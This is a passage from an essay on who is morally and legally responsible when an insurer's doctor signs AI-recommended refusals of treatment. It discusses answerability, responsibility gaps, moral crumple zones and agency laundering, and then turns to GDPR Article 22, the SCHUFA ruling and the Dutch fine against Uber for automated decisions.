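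Baum and colleagues concede that comparing track records can help when one party's is clearly better. But they argue that the two records are often equally good, and that success can be hard to measure, since a company rarely learns whether it hired the best applicant. The insurer has a similar problem. If it counts a refusal as correct whenever the patient does not appeal, the program's record will look better when patients are too ill to appeal. A good overall record can also hide a bias, such as one against requests on the old paper form.

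The program's record, however excellent, is a poor answer to a patient who asks why his operation was refused. If the doctor tells him that the policy covers the operation only after six months of physiotherapy, he can reply that he has completed six months. But he has no way to show that his case is the exception if she tells him only that the program is right nine times out of ten. The record gives her a reason to believe that the refusal is correct, which may protect her from blame, but he cannot learn from it what counts against his treatment.

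### Explanations that may be false

The insurer could instead attach an explanation to each recommendation. Baum and colleagues think a good explanation would identify which facts counted for or against the recommendation, how strongly they counted, and which facts cancelled others. Suppose the hiring system's data include the fact that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Its explanation could state that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. But Herbert still would not know whether the bribe only cancelled the value of her degree or also counted as evidence against her integrity. He might accept one of these reasons and not the other.

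Such explanations may be impossible for many modern systems. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may have no reasoning process to describe, or one that nobody can access or understand. They suggest using approximations, such as a method called LIME, which builds a simple model that behaves like the complex one for inputs similar to the case, and then explains the simple model. They point out that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify far more complex processes and are still useful.

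However, a simplified explanation can leave out the one factor that mattered. Suppose the program recommends refusing an operation because the request came on the old paper form, but the stated reason is that the patient has had too little physiotherapy. The doctor opens the file, sees that he has had only two months, and signs. She now has a true and relevant reason to give him. For answering him about his own case, it hardly matters what produced the recommendation.

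It matters a great deal to whether she knows what she is doing. If the program ignores missing physiotherapy when requests arrive online, she is enforcing the rule only against people who apply on paper. Like Herbert, she knows she is refusing a request but not that she is treating a group unfairly. The false explanation may be worse than none, because it gives her a good reason to stop looking. She could not discover the problem by reading one patient's file, however carefully, so an auditor would have to run tests to expose it.

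### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues that a person may owe an answer even if she has judged well. He developed this view in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

Kiener's account starts from the driver's role, which carries a duty to guard against accidents. A surgeon likewise has a duty to guard against harm during operations, and the insurer's doctor has a duty to guard against wrong refusals. Kiener proposes that a person who has such a duty and causes harm of the type it concerns is answerable for that harm, even if she did not neglect the duty. A driver who took every precaution must still explain to the child's parents what happened and assure them that he took care.

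Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because, like strict liability in law, it does not depend on intention or negligence. Evidence of care does not affect strict liability, but the driver can use it to show that he does not deserve blame. His answer can be short and need not include a technical account of the accident.

Kiener supports the view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect the child becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. We would find him callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

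Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case but doesn't claim it is conclusive. The parents' demand for an answer seems to apply to the driver in a way that it doesn't apply to a passenger who was also in the lorry. This favours Kiener's explanation over the alternative that the driver owes the parents kindness and information because he was there, without being responsible for the death.

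Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the driver neither endorses a reason for hitting the child nor has grounds to drive differently in future. Shoemaker also argues that people are answerable only if they had access to the reasons against what they did. Access requires both the ability and the opportunity to respond to those reasons. The driver could not foresee the accident, so he had no opportunity to respond to them.

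Kiener's reply appears in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which applies strict answerability to people who set rules for AI agents in advance. He accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but says that it can come before the accident, when the driver could check his brakes and choose a safe speed. The reasons for taking such precautions are the same as the reasons against hitting anyone, so the driver was already responding to those reasons when he took the precautions.

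Kiener's reply works for the driver, but it makes answerability depend on which precautions a person could take. The doctor might have read a sample of full files, reported faults in the summaries or asked for a lower quota. If the insurer allowed none of this, she also lacked the earlier opportunity, and the reply would not show that she has to answer for the harm. It would still apply to the managers who set the quota.

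There may be another way for the signature to create a duty to answer. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, suggests that "taking responsibility" could be a normative power, meaning an ability to change one's obligations by an act such as making a promise. If so, the doctor could make herself answerable by signing. The patient could then ask her for reasons, but signing would not provide her with any.

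### Justifications, excuses and apologies

Suppose the patient asks about the refusal that overlooked the surgeon's letter. The doctor could justify it by showing that it was correct, for instance because the policy excludes the operation whatever the surgeon thinks. She could instead excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but showing that it would be unfair to blame her, perhaps because the provider had assured her that the summaries were complete. Once she knows that the summaries can omit letters, she can't use this excuse with the next patient.

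If the doctor can neither justify nor excuse the refusal, she is open to blame. She can then apologise, acknowledging her part in the wrong and trying to put it right. Kiener thinks that someone who was not at fault, such as the lorry driver, may sometimes owe an apology too. But an apology does not explain to the patient why his treatment was refused. He is entitled to an answer even if she cannot reconstruct how the program reached its recommendation.

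A person affected by a decision may also deserve more than an answer. Baum, Mantel and colleagues think April should be able to resent somebody for discriminating against her and demand that they admit it and make amends. Strict answerability guarantees her an explanation, but she has nobody to resent if everybody took proper care.

### Bearing the weight of the decision

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that doctors and judges owe something to the people they make decisions about at the time of the decision, as well as an answer afterwards. Their roles give them duties to a particular patient or defendant, including what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Susienka thinks showing this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision. That person must endorse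 the judgement for this individual, aware of what it will mean for the individual's life.

Susienka doubts that an AI system can do this, because it is not self-conscious and does not share human vulnerability. A patient who loses cover for a life-saving treatment because of a program's output is therefore not shown respect, even if a doctor would have made the same decision. She thinks that giving a person the power to override the output and sign the decision may not help, because that person faces pressure to accept the output. The insurer's doctor has a simpler problem, because nobody can grasp in eight hours what 240 refusals mean for the patients' lives.

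Susienka also thinks that handing over decisions harms the people who used to make them, because they stop reflecting on the rules behind those decisions. A doctor who has to confront each refusal might come to think the physiotherapy rule is cruel to patients in severe pain. If the program applies the rule instead, perhaps nobody will question it.

But a patient may care more about getting the right decision than about who makes it. In the earlier example, the program was right 90 times in 100 and the doctor 80, so an insurer that relied on the doctor alone would make ten more wrong decisions in every hundred. Patients it wrongly refused could complain that it had sacrificed their treatment so that somebody could feel the weight of refusing it. Giving people what they are entitled to is also a way of respecting them. Susienka accepts that the benefits of AI may sometimes justify the loss,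 and she would not force a human judge on someone who expected bias and preferred a machine, though she claims that something is lost even then.

She is less convincing when she argues that probabilities give no information about any individual case, and that people deserve a judgement about themselves instead of a report on others like them. Doctors rely on statistics whenever they apply the results of a clinical trial, and ignoring those results would not show a patient more respect.

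Accuracy and respect also conflict less often than the objection suggests. The doctor can read the file, consult the program, conclude that a refusal is right and tell the patient so herself. This is easy enough in the 74 files where she and the program agree. In the other 26, it is usually more accurate for her to sign the program's decision than her own. She can do so sincerely if the program's record persuades her that she is probably mistaken. If it does not, and she signs anyway, she passes on a decision that nobody has endorsed.

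### What the signed record would contain

Suppose the doctor refuses to approve a back operation, and the insurer wants a record that will let her answer for the decision a year later. For Scanlon and Smith, the record should contain her own reason for refusing, for example, that the policy requires six months of physiotherapy and the patient has had only two. It should also include what she thought counted in favour of the operation. "Refused in line with the program's recommendation" would not be enough.

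Answering Shoemaker's questions about regard requires evidence of how the reviewer treated the patient's interests. The record would have to show which documents she opened, how long she had, and what she knew about gaps in the summaries. This evidence could count against her, but it could also protect her, since it would show that the insurer gave her two minutes.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues would have her also record the program's reasons as she saw them when she signed, and the weight of each. If she had disagreed with the recommendation, she would note why and how she resolved the disagreement. On Lange's account, she could record less about the program's reasoning but would need its error rate for this kind of request and a list of the documents it had processed. She would also note anything she knew that the program had not taken into account.

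On Kiener's view, the record should list the precautions that the signer and the insurer took against wrong refusals, and name someone the patient can demand an answer from. It should also list the managers' precautions, because the signer may have had no power to take them herself.

No record could prove that the doctor took moral responsibility for the decision. A letter from her to the patient showing that she understood what the refusal would mean for him would be better evidence than a completed form. She could not write such a letter in two minutes. The insurer might have the program draft it for her to sign, but then the patient would be reading the program's reasons under the doctor's name.

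## Philosophical argument: gaps, shared responsibility and scapegoats

When a patient is denied an operation because the program left a surgeon's letter out of its summary, the doctor, the provider and the insurer's managers may all have an excuse. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for a harm like this, while others think many people are. The answer affects whether the insurer needs someone to sign the decision at all.

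### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the user what a device will do, and so passes control of it from the manufacturer to the user. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias thinks that machines which keep learning while they work fit neither case:

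1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between actions in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given case.
3. Therefore, neither of them is responsible when it unforeseeably causes harm.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
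5. Therefore, there will be harms for which nobody is responsible, and the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot prevent this.

In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn where people want to go by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but a system that learns this way has to make some errors.

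Matthias considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this "trivial solution" using the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. If every machine could have its own expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. But the insurer does have doctors, and it bought the program so that each of them could handle more refusals. Matthias adds that supervision can also be impossible for economic reasons. The insurer could make this excuse, since reading every file would take five doctors and it pays for one. But that was its choice, so it helped create any gap that results.

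The step from premise 2 to the first conclusion is also doubtful. If the insurer knows that 5 per cent of its refusals are wrong, it can expect 12 wrong refusals in every 240, even though it can't predict which patients will suffer. Matthias answers a similar point by saying that statistics don't guarantee against errors and so don't help to settle who is responsible. Yet someone who throws bricks from a roof into a crowded street is to blame for the injuries even though he couldn't have predicted whom he would hit. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is the main one for an insurer deciding how many errors to tolerate.

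If Matthias is right, the doctor's signature doesn't solve the problem unless she also has the control that the manufacturer and the operator lack. Without that control, blaming her would be the injustice he wants to avoid. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance. The patient could be compensated this way without anyone signing for the decision.

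### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias describes only one of four gaps, and that all four can arise with systems that do not learn. Matthias describes the "culpability gap", in which people act wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse. Its causes include unpredictable machines and processes that involve many people and organizations. For example, an automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

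A "moral accountability gap" is a lack of answerability, in which people cannot explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis, even if nobody wants to blame her.

The "public accountability gap" concerns what public agencies owe to citizens. Caseworkers used to have wide discretion over cases, but software has moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private contractors. Their work is usually invisible to courts and the public. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems they had built.

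The "active responsibility gap" concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people do not recognise these duties. A technology manager, for example, may sincerely believe that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern. Others know their duties but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. Soldiers with a new weapon may know the laws of war but break them because they have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

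A doctor's signature affects each of these gaps differently. It gives the patient someone to ask, which helps with moral accountability if the doctor knows the reasons for the refusal. It does not make her culpable if she has a good excuse. It may also widen the active responsibility gap, because an engineer who knows that a doctor signs every refusal may feel less need to check whether the program can read scanned letters. A public agency would have a further problem, because no one could learn about the programmers' choices from its caseworkers' signatures.

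### Doubts about the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides those who have replied to Matthias into sceptics who doubt that gaps exist, people who accept gaps without much concern, and people who are concerned about them. Daniel Tigard, a sceptic, opposes both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he denies that technology has created one, because he thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. For example, a patient who can't fairly blame his doctor may still be able to demand an explanation from her. That is true, but a patient who has been wronged and can fairly blame nobody might reasonably want more than an explanation.

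Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputes the idea that nobody has control. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even though the weapon selects its own actions, and that people can be responsible for such harm because they are in command. The insurer's managers are in a similar position. They cannot predict each recommendation, but they can decide whether to use the program, which requests it handles and when to switch it off. If Himmelreich is right, anyone looking for a responsible person should start with the managers, who remain responsible whether or not a doctor signs.

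Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps might occur but thinks they need not concern us much. Whether he is right depends on what we would lose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that victims' anger will have no proper target. An insurer could address the first two problems by paying for every wrongful refusal, whether or not anyone was to blame. The cost would give it a reason to take care. Payment would not address the third problem, because being paid is different from having someone admit they wronged you.

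Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) also accept some gaps. We tolerate the occasional bridge collapse when everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that, in Simpson and Müller's view, society should reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person. The second requirement matters because the total can fall while some people face an unfairly high risk. Suppose the insurer refuses 200 online requests and 40 on the old paper form, and 5 per cent of the refusals in each group are wrong, making 12 errors. A new program makes two errors with the online requests and eight with the paper ones. The total falls to ten, but the risk of error for a patient who used the paper form rises from 5 per cent to 20.

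Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this approach assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but nobody has settled how often a program may leave a surgeon's letter out of a summary. Until somebody does, we can't tell whether the insurer took reasonable care.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that a harm may be blameless if everyone kept the risk within acceptable limits, and that otherwise the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the problem as a control gap, where a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable because its control over its behaviour falls short of the guidance control it should emulate. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing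 the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The insurer seems to have both problems. Its records don't show who knew about the missing letters, and the managers have more control over the outcome than the doctor who signs.

This shifts attention from whom to blame to how to make the process safer. A doctor who reliably catches dangerous refusals adds control, and the insurer should keep her even if nobody ever needs to blame her. If she overturns more correct refusals than wrong ones and does not reduce serious harm, her signature adds no useful control, and the insurer would do better to spend her salary on repairing the program.

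The remaining disagreement is about blameless harm. As Kiener points out, a responsibility gap requires both that nobody is responsible and that somebody ought to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a gap because nobody ought to be. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think that a blameless harm calls for no blame, so it leaves no gap. A critic could reply that the patient is still owed an answer, but giving him one does not require the insurer to find someone to blame.

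### Many hands and the organisation

In 1980, more than two decades before Matthias's paper, Dennis Thompson described a closely related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to examine what each official contributed and whether that official had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected both the hierarchical answer, which places responsibility on whoever is at the top, and the collective answer, which places it on the group.

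Applying Thompson's method to the insurer might reveal a serious failing, such as a manager who read a complaint about missing letters and ignored it. But it might reveal only small failings by an engineer who tested too few scanned documents, a manager who was slightly too optimistic about the workload and a doctor who should have complained sooner. None of these failings seems bad enough to match the harm.

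One response is to hold the organisation itself responsible. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and can control which one it takes. He thinks companies can meet these conditions, partly because a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

Suppose three managers must decide whether to start using the program. They agree to go ahead only if the summaries are complete and two minutes is long enough to check one. The first manager believes both. The second believes the summaries are complete but two minutes is too short. The third believes two minutes is enough but the summaries are incomplete. They vote on each condition separately, and both pass two to one, so the insurer goes ahead even though two of the three managers think it should not.

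If the patient asks these two managers to justify the decision, each can truthfully reply that they did not believe in it. The insurer can't give that reply, because it reached the decision by its own procedure. Since it can also explain and change the decision, it is the natural body for the patient to question first. It also has the records, the money to compensate him and the power to lower the quota, none of which the doctor has.

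Blaming the managers does not rule out holding the insurer responsible. One objection is that talking about the insurer's responsibility lets the managers off too lightly, because they chose the procedure and should have objected if they could see that it would approve a plan most of them thought unsafe. Pettit can agree that the managers may be to blame as well.

Another objection is that a company has, in a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote, "no soul to blame and no body to kick". It may pass a fine on to its customers through higher premiums. It also cannot feel guilt, so it is a poor target if blame requires a target that can. But a company can still acknowledge a wrong and change its practices, which is much of what a patient could want from blaming it.

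If organisations can be responsible in their own right, the patient can hold the insurer itself responsible, even without a signer. The insurer would still need people to speak for it, but they could be people who know how the whole process works, and they would answer for the insurer's decision, not only their own.

### Responsible in full, though not alone

As Kiener explains, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes being fully responsible for something from being solely responsible for it. On this view, the doctor is not less responsible just because the insurer is responsible too, even if the insurer's responsibility is greater. For example, if two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death, though neither is solely responsible.

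The insurer's case is different, because no single contribution was enough to cause the harm. The program dropped the letter, the quota left no time to look for it, and the doctor signed. If any of these had been different, the patient would have had his operation. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that in such cases each person's responsibility is proportional to their causal contribution, and that people are responsible only for the part of the outcome they cause. Kiener replies that Bernstein confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole outcome. When three people each load a third of a lorry, each causes a separate part of the full load. But the patient's loss of his operation can't be divided into parts like this, so the doctor partly caused the whole loss.

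Kiener accepts that people may contribute to different degrees and that this can affect how much blame they deserve. He holds that a person is either answerable or not, so the degree of their contribution does not affect whether they are answerable, though it may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the patient should approach first. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up, and the robot unexpectedly wrenches an old man's shoulders. On her account, the home and the robot's designers share responsibility for his injury.

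Compensation does divide into shares. A court can order three parties to each pay a third of the patient's compensation, and he should not receive the full sum three times. People may expect blame to divide the same way because they often discuss the two together.

Adding a signer therefore does not reduce the responsibility of an insurer's managers, since it does not undo whatever they did wrong before. Likewise, requiring ten doctors to sign each refusal would not leave each with a tenth of the responsibility. If all ten signed carelessly, all ten could be fully to blame, and none could excuse herself by saying that the other nine would have let the refusal through anyway.

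Kiener therefore thinks the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsibility. So many people are answerable for a harm that we cannot hold them all to account in practice, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. The second claim seems too strong. A patient who starts with the managers because they had the most power is not choosing at random. It would be arbitrary, though, to single out the doctor merely because her name is at the bottom of the letter.

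### The crumple zone and the laundry

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Some see an example in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where prosecutors charged a self-driving car's safety driver but not the company testing it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that an operator who takes the blame may help keep a faulty AI system in use. They also cite Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight can make a controversial government algorithm look legitimate and shield the agency and its supplier from accountability.

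H. L. A. Hart's account of punishment helps explain what is wrong with this. Hart argued in 1968 that it is fair to punish people only if, when they acted, they had the normal capacity to do what the law required and a fair opportunity to use it. A similar principle plausibly applies to serious moral blame. The insurer's doctor has the capacity to notice a surgeon's letter, but she has no fair opportunity to do so if the program hides it among 240 files. Blaming her for missing it therefore wrongs her, even if everyone who blames her is sincere.

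Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) identify another wrong, which they call agency laundering. A person launders their agency when they hide their moral responsibility for bad results by having a technology or process act for them, and thereby keep others from demanding an account. Suppose the insurer's managers want to refuse more operations, so they choose a strict threshold for the program and then tell patients that an objective system assessed their requests. The patients then believe there is nobody to argue with.

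Unlike a responsibility gap, agency laundering requires somebody to be responsible. It wrongs the patient by keeping him from the people who owe him an explanation, whereas a moral crumple zone wrongs the person who takes the blame. Either can occur without the other. If the managers blame the program and no doctor signs, they launder their agency without making anyone a scapegoat. They treat a doctor unfairly, but don't launder their agency, if they openly accept their part and still dismiss her for an error she could not have caught.

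A signer makes it possible to do both at once. The managers can send patients' complaints to "the reviewing physician", who did not choose the threshold and can't explain it. Giving her enough time and full files would satisfy Hart's principle, because she would then have a fair chance to avoid errors. But the managers could still be laundering their agency, since the patient would still not know about the threshold. To prevent this, the insurer would have to tell the patient who set the threshold and why.

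### Volunteering for responsibility

It might matter whether the person who takes the blame has agreed to do so. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that a sufficiently senior and well-informed commander could accept responsibility in advance for everything autonomous weapons do, including things he neither causes nor foresees. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The commander would be open to blame and punishment, and nobody could hold the post without accepting these terms. They compare this with medical consent, since a patient who agrees to an operation also accepts some of its risks, and with the way people take on new duties when they start a job.

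Kiener objects that an agreement of this kind cannot make someone blameworthy. If the commander did nothing wrong, it makes no sense to blame him even if he agreed to it, just as nobody becomes hateful by declaring that they deserve hatred. If he did do something wrong, he is to blame without the agreement. The objection also applies to punishment, because punishment expresses blame.

Champagne and Tonkens might reply that the law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Kiener answers that such offences are usually minor, carry little stigma and fall on people who profit from a risky activity. None of this is true of a commander convicted of killing civilians. Making the agreement more voluntary would be fairer to commanders, but they might then decline it, and the responsibility gap would remain.

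Kiener thinks that people can volunteer, before or after a harm happens, for the more modest role of answering for it. In his work on abundance, he suggests that volunteers need not create any new responsibility. Many people are already answerable, on his account of strict answerability, and a volunteer gives the others permission to turn to her first, so singling her out is no longer unjust. This is a good way to understand a signature, provided that the signer knows enough to answer. The insurer's head of claims would be a better volunteer than the doctor, since she knows how the managers chose the threshold and can change it.

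Suppose the doctor's contract says that she "assumes full responsibility" for each refusal she signs. She needs the job, and every other insurer uses the same clause. Her lack of an acceptable alternative doesn't by itself invalidate her agreement. A patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative either, and his consent to it is valid. It matters more who made the alternatives so bad, and why. The surgeon did not cause the patient's illness and is trying to help him, whereas the insurer set the quota that makes errors likely, and the clause protects the insurer.

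The doctor also knows less when she signs her contract than a patient should know before surgery. A surgeon can describe the operation's main risks, but the doctor doesn't know which patients she will harm or how. And she agrees only once, while a patient can change his mind until the operation begins.

The insurer could improve on this by letting her leave any refusal unsigned, without penalty and without giving a reason. If she left 30 of the 240 unsigned, they would go to a colleague with time to read the full files. Her signature on each of the other 210 would then reflect a choice she made about that case. If the insurer instead counted unsigned files against her in her annual review, her consent would mean little more than it did before.

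Even if the doctor consents freely, she can waive only her own complaint that it is unfair to single her out, as people do when they volunteer for unpleasant tasks. The patient's claim to an explanation from the managers isn't hers to waive. Her consent might therefore make the moral crumple zone fair to her without ending the agency laundering.

### Gaps worth having

All these proposals assume that it is better for someone to be responsible. John Danaher (2022) disputes this in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that we should sometimes welcome a gap. He starts from tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. If an insurer can afford only one of two life-saving treatments, whoever decides between the patients will do something terrible to one of them.

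Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can pretend that it isn't tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Passing it on normally just moves the burden to another person. Giving the choice to a machine may spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the choice in the way a human decision-maker would have been.

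This argument covers few of the insurer's refusals. Overlooking a surgeon's letter is a mistake, and a choice with a right answer isn't tragic. Even where the choice is tragic, managers have to tell the program how to weigh one patient's life expectancy against another's pain, so they face the same choice in a general form. Danaher could reply that it is still better for a few managers to face it once than for a doctor to face it every day. That may be right, but the managers will never meet the patients, so they may find the choice easier than they should.

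Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring (2023) argue, without relying on tragedy or distress, that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing even if she never feels guilty. Suppose two insurers each make 12 wrongful refusals a day. At one, careless doctors sign the refusals, while at the other a program issues them and nobody is to blame. The patients fare equally badly, but the first insurer's doctors have also become wrongdoers, which is a further bad thing. So there is some reason to prefer the second insurer, especially where wrongdoing is likely.

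Munch and colleagues do not say that this reason is always decisive, and it seems fairly weak. If careful doctors would have prevented even one of the 12 refusals, sparing the doctors a moral risk hardly justifies the harm to that patient. A doctor with enough time can also avoid wrongdoing by doing her job well, and removing her takes away her chance to earn credit for protecting patients.

It is also unclear whether the second insurer has a responsibility gap. If its managers knew that the program would make 12 wrongful refusals a day and used it to save money, then on Porter's account they are to blame, even though automation would have spared the doctors from blame. The managers would avoid blame only if the insurer reduced the risk until using the program was justified, and most of the 12 refusals should then have disappeared.

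The argument is more persuasive where a signer could not make any difference. For example, a doctor who signs the 200 refusals a day for treatments the policy plainly excludes protects nobody, but she risks becoming complicit if the exclusion is cruel. The insurer could send these refusals under the name of the manager who approved the exclusion and can defend or repeal it. The doctor would then read the other 40 files and sign only those refusals she is prepared to explain.

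## Statutes and rulings: what the law asks of the reviewer and who is liable

An insurer in the European Union has a legal reason to employ a doctor to sign off on AI decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. If the doctor's two-minute review of each case counts as real human involvement, her refusals fall outside the article. If it doesn't, the insurer makes 240 automated decisions a day and needs a legal ground for them.

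The decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it uses health data, the patient must also have explicitly consented to that use, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest. The insurer's program reads medical files, so the insurance contract alone would not be enough.

### When a score is already the decision

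The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

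The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that SCHUFA did not fall outside Article 22 just because somebody at the bank took the last step. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

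The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If they had treated only the bank as making a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Tracing fails for a similar reason when the insurer's engineer understands the program but only its doctor expects to answer for it. The CJEU closed the gap by placing the legal duty on SCHUFA, which knew how the score was produced.

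"Draws strongly" is harder to apply to the insurer's doctor. On the day when she caught three wrong refusals and overturned five correct ones, she followed the program in 232 of 240 cases, or 97 per cent, which looks like "almost all cases". A colleague who read 48 full files in a day and overrode the program once, because it made only one mistake, would have followed it in 98 per cent of her cases. But nobody would call her a rubber stamp, because she would have noticed more mistakes if there had been more. A court can't see this from the rate of agreement, so it would need evidence of what each doctor read and what she does when a recommendation is wrong.

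SCHUFA also involved separate companies, which the court stressed when it explained the gap. An insurer that runs the program itself can't claim that somebody else made the decision, so it would argue instead that the decision was not *solely* automated. The judgment contains little on that question because nobody disputed that software had calculated the score.

A related problem arises when software only chooses whom to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, advised that public bodies may select people this way without a specific law if they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. A member of the Dutch parliament asked how this fitted with SCHUFA and whether the European interpretation was stricter (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*,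 2025). The answer may depend on what happens while a case is waiting for review. Being selected may do a family little harm if the agency keeps paying their benefits until an official has read the file, but if it stops the payments at once, the software's selection has already seriously harmed them by then.

### Symbolic reviewers and absent ones

Some drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 a lower court accepted that Uber's staff had taken part in the decisions. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement had been little more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated. So a company can have people in the process and still fall under Article 22.

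The Dutch regulator's later case against Uber rests on a simpler finding, that the company made unlawful automated decisions about drivers' accounts. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824.99 million for incidents between 2018 and 2022. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some accounts whose ratings stayed low. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. According to the board, Uber has since stopped the violations.

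In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore doesn't settle how much a reviewer must do. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Uber disputes the facts and the amount. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. If Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, a large part of the regulator's case fails. Its point about suspensions is weaker, since a driver who loses a week's income may miss a rent payment even if Uber later restores the account.

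Uber also says that few drivers suffered, and that it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Low numbers could be a reason to reduce the fine, but they are no defence, because Article 22 protects each person separately. The figure also covers only one year and leaves out the fraud cases. The regulator based the fine on turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4 per cent.

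The regulator's guidance is more useful to the insurer than the fine is. Its consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on European guidelines, scientific literature and some court decisions. According to PPC Land's summary of the draft, a reviewer must have genuine authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when there is reason to. The final version, released in July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take into account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

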